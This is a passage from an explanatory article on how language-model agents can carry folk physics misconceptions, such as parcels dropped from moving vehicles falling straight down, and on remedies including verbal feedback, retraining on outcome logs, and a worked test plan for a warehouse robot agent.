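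Almost all the open models also did worse on a scene that obeys normal physics, in which a large, light object bounces off a small, heavy one, so violations of physics can't explain every drop in performance. The researchers suggest that models confuse size with mass.

InPhyRe requires models to replace true physics with false physics. An agent with a folk misconception has to do the opposite, which should be easier because its training text also contains the correct physics. Examples of normal collisions, again with written answers, brought three of the open models close to 100 percent on normal scenes. A developer should therefore give the agent feedback in words, with the prediction next to the result, such as "predicted 0 metres, observed 20 metres". Testing the agent on a different object afterwards is also useful, since it may only have copied the last answer.

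### Training on what happened

A developer who can retrain the model can train it on records of what actions led to instead of people's descriptions. The method can still be next-word prediction, with the recorded outcome as the text to predict. Training on people's descriptions can reward the mistaken belief that a package dropped from a moving drone falls straight down, but training on a drone's logs would penalise it, because in the logs every package released at speed lands ahead of the release point.

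Several recent projects train models on outcomes. *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (2026) describes a program that creates random scenes in MuJoCo, records what happens, and turns the recordings into questions and answers for training a language model. *Dyna-Mind* (2025) first trains agents to reason about future states, using examples built from real interactions, and then has them practise the tasks with feedback on both the final outcome and the intermediate steps. Text-based world models predict in words what will follow an action. Chu and colleagues list Word2World (2025), WebWorld (2026) and RWML (2026), but in their comparison they don't credit any of the three with reliably obeying the rules of its environment.

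None of these projects appears to have tested a model for a folk misconception before and after training, and there are reasons to doubt that the training would remove one. If a company's drones have always hovered before releasing packages, its logs are consistent with the belief that dropped objects always fall straight down. A simulator can produce releases from a moving drone, but someone has to realise that the logs lack them. The model may also learn the correct outcomes only for text that looks like a log or a physics question, and keep the old assumption elsewhere, as students do with their intuitions.

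Experiments with implanted beliefs show that further training can change how a model acts, and a correction that agrees with physics textbooks should be easier to teach than a falsehood. To test whether the correction worked, a developer could give the model the package problem as an exam question, a story and a delivery instruction, before and after training. Retraining is the most expensive remedy, and the developer has to repeat every other safety test on the new model.

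### A test plan for a warehouse robot

Suppose a language model agent plans the work of wheeled robots in a warehouse. The robots drop parcels into bins as they drive past, push crates across the floor and share the aisles with human workers. The first step is to find where a folk belief would matter. A parcel released 50 centimetres above a bin falls for 0.32 seconds and goes in if it lands within 20 centimetres of the bin's centre. The table shows what happens if the agent plans as if parcels fall straight down and so has the robots release them directly above the centre.

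| Robot's speed | Distance from centre | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0 cm | In the bin |
| 0.5 m/s | 16 cm | In the bin |
| 1 m/s | 32 cm | Misses |
| 1.5 m/s | 48 cm | Misses |

A test at low speed would therefore miss the problem. The rest of the plan could go as follows:

1. Run the agent in a simulator with its working prompt, tools and settings. Give it each of the four speeds in 30 different wordings, and have it record the speed and the expected landing point before each release, as in the proposed test with a simulated drone.
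2. Give the agent a program that calculates landing points, and count how often it uses the program without a reminder. Then have the control software run the calculation before every release. Feed in a wrong speed once or twice to see whether anything catches it.
3. Let a real robot drop foam parcels and push empty crates in a fenced-off area. After each attempt, tell the agent in words what it predicted and what happened. Check whether its next prediction improves, and whether the improvement carries over to a different object or a smoother floor.
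4. Test its expectations about people on records instead of live staff. Show it several hundred past encounters in the aisles, ask what the worker did next, and see whether it expects people to take the most sensible route more often than they do.
5. Estimate the cost of the remaining errors, using the chain from belief to outcome, and compare it with the cost of each remedy. If the robots make 5,000 drops a day, stopping for two seconds at each one uses up 2.8 hours of robot time. An automatic calculation uses almost none once engineers have built it.
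6. Repeat the tests whenever the model, the prompt, the speed limit or the floor changes.

Even 300 runs without a mistake rule out only error rates above about 1 percent. At 5,000 drops a day, a 1 percent error rate would mean 50 misplaced parcels daily, so the automatic check is worth having even for an agent that passes.
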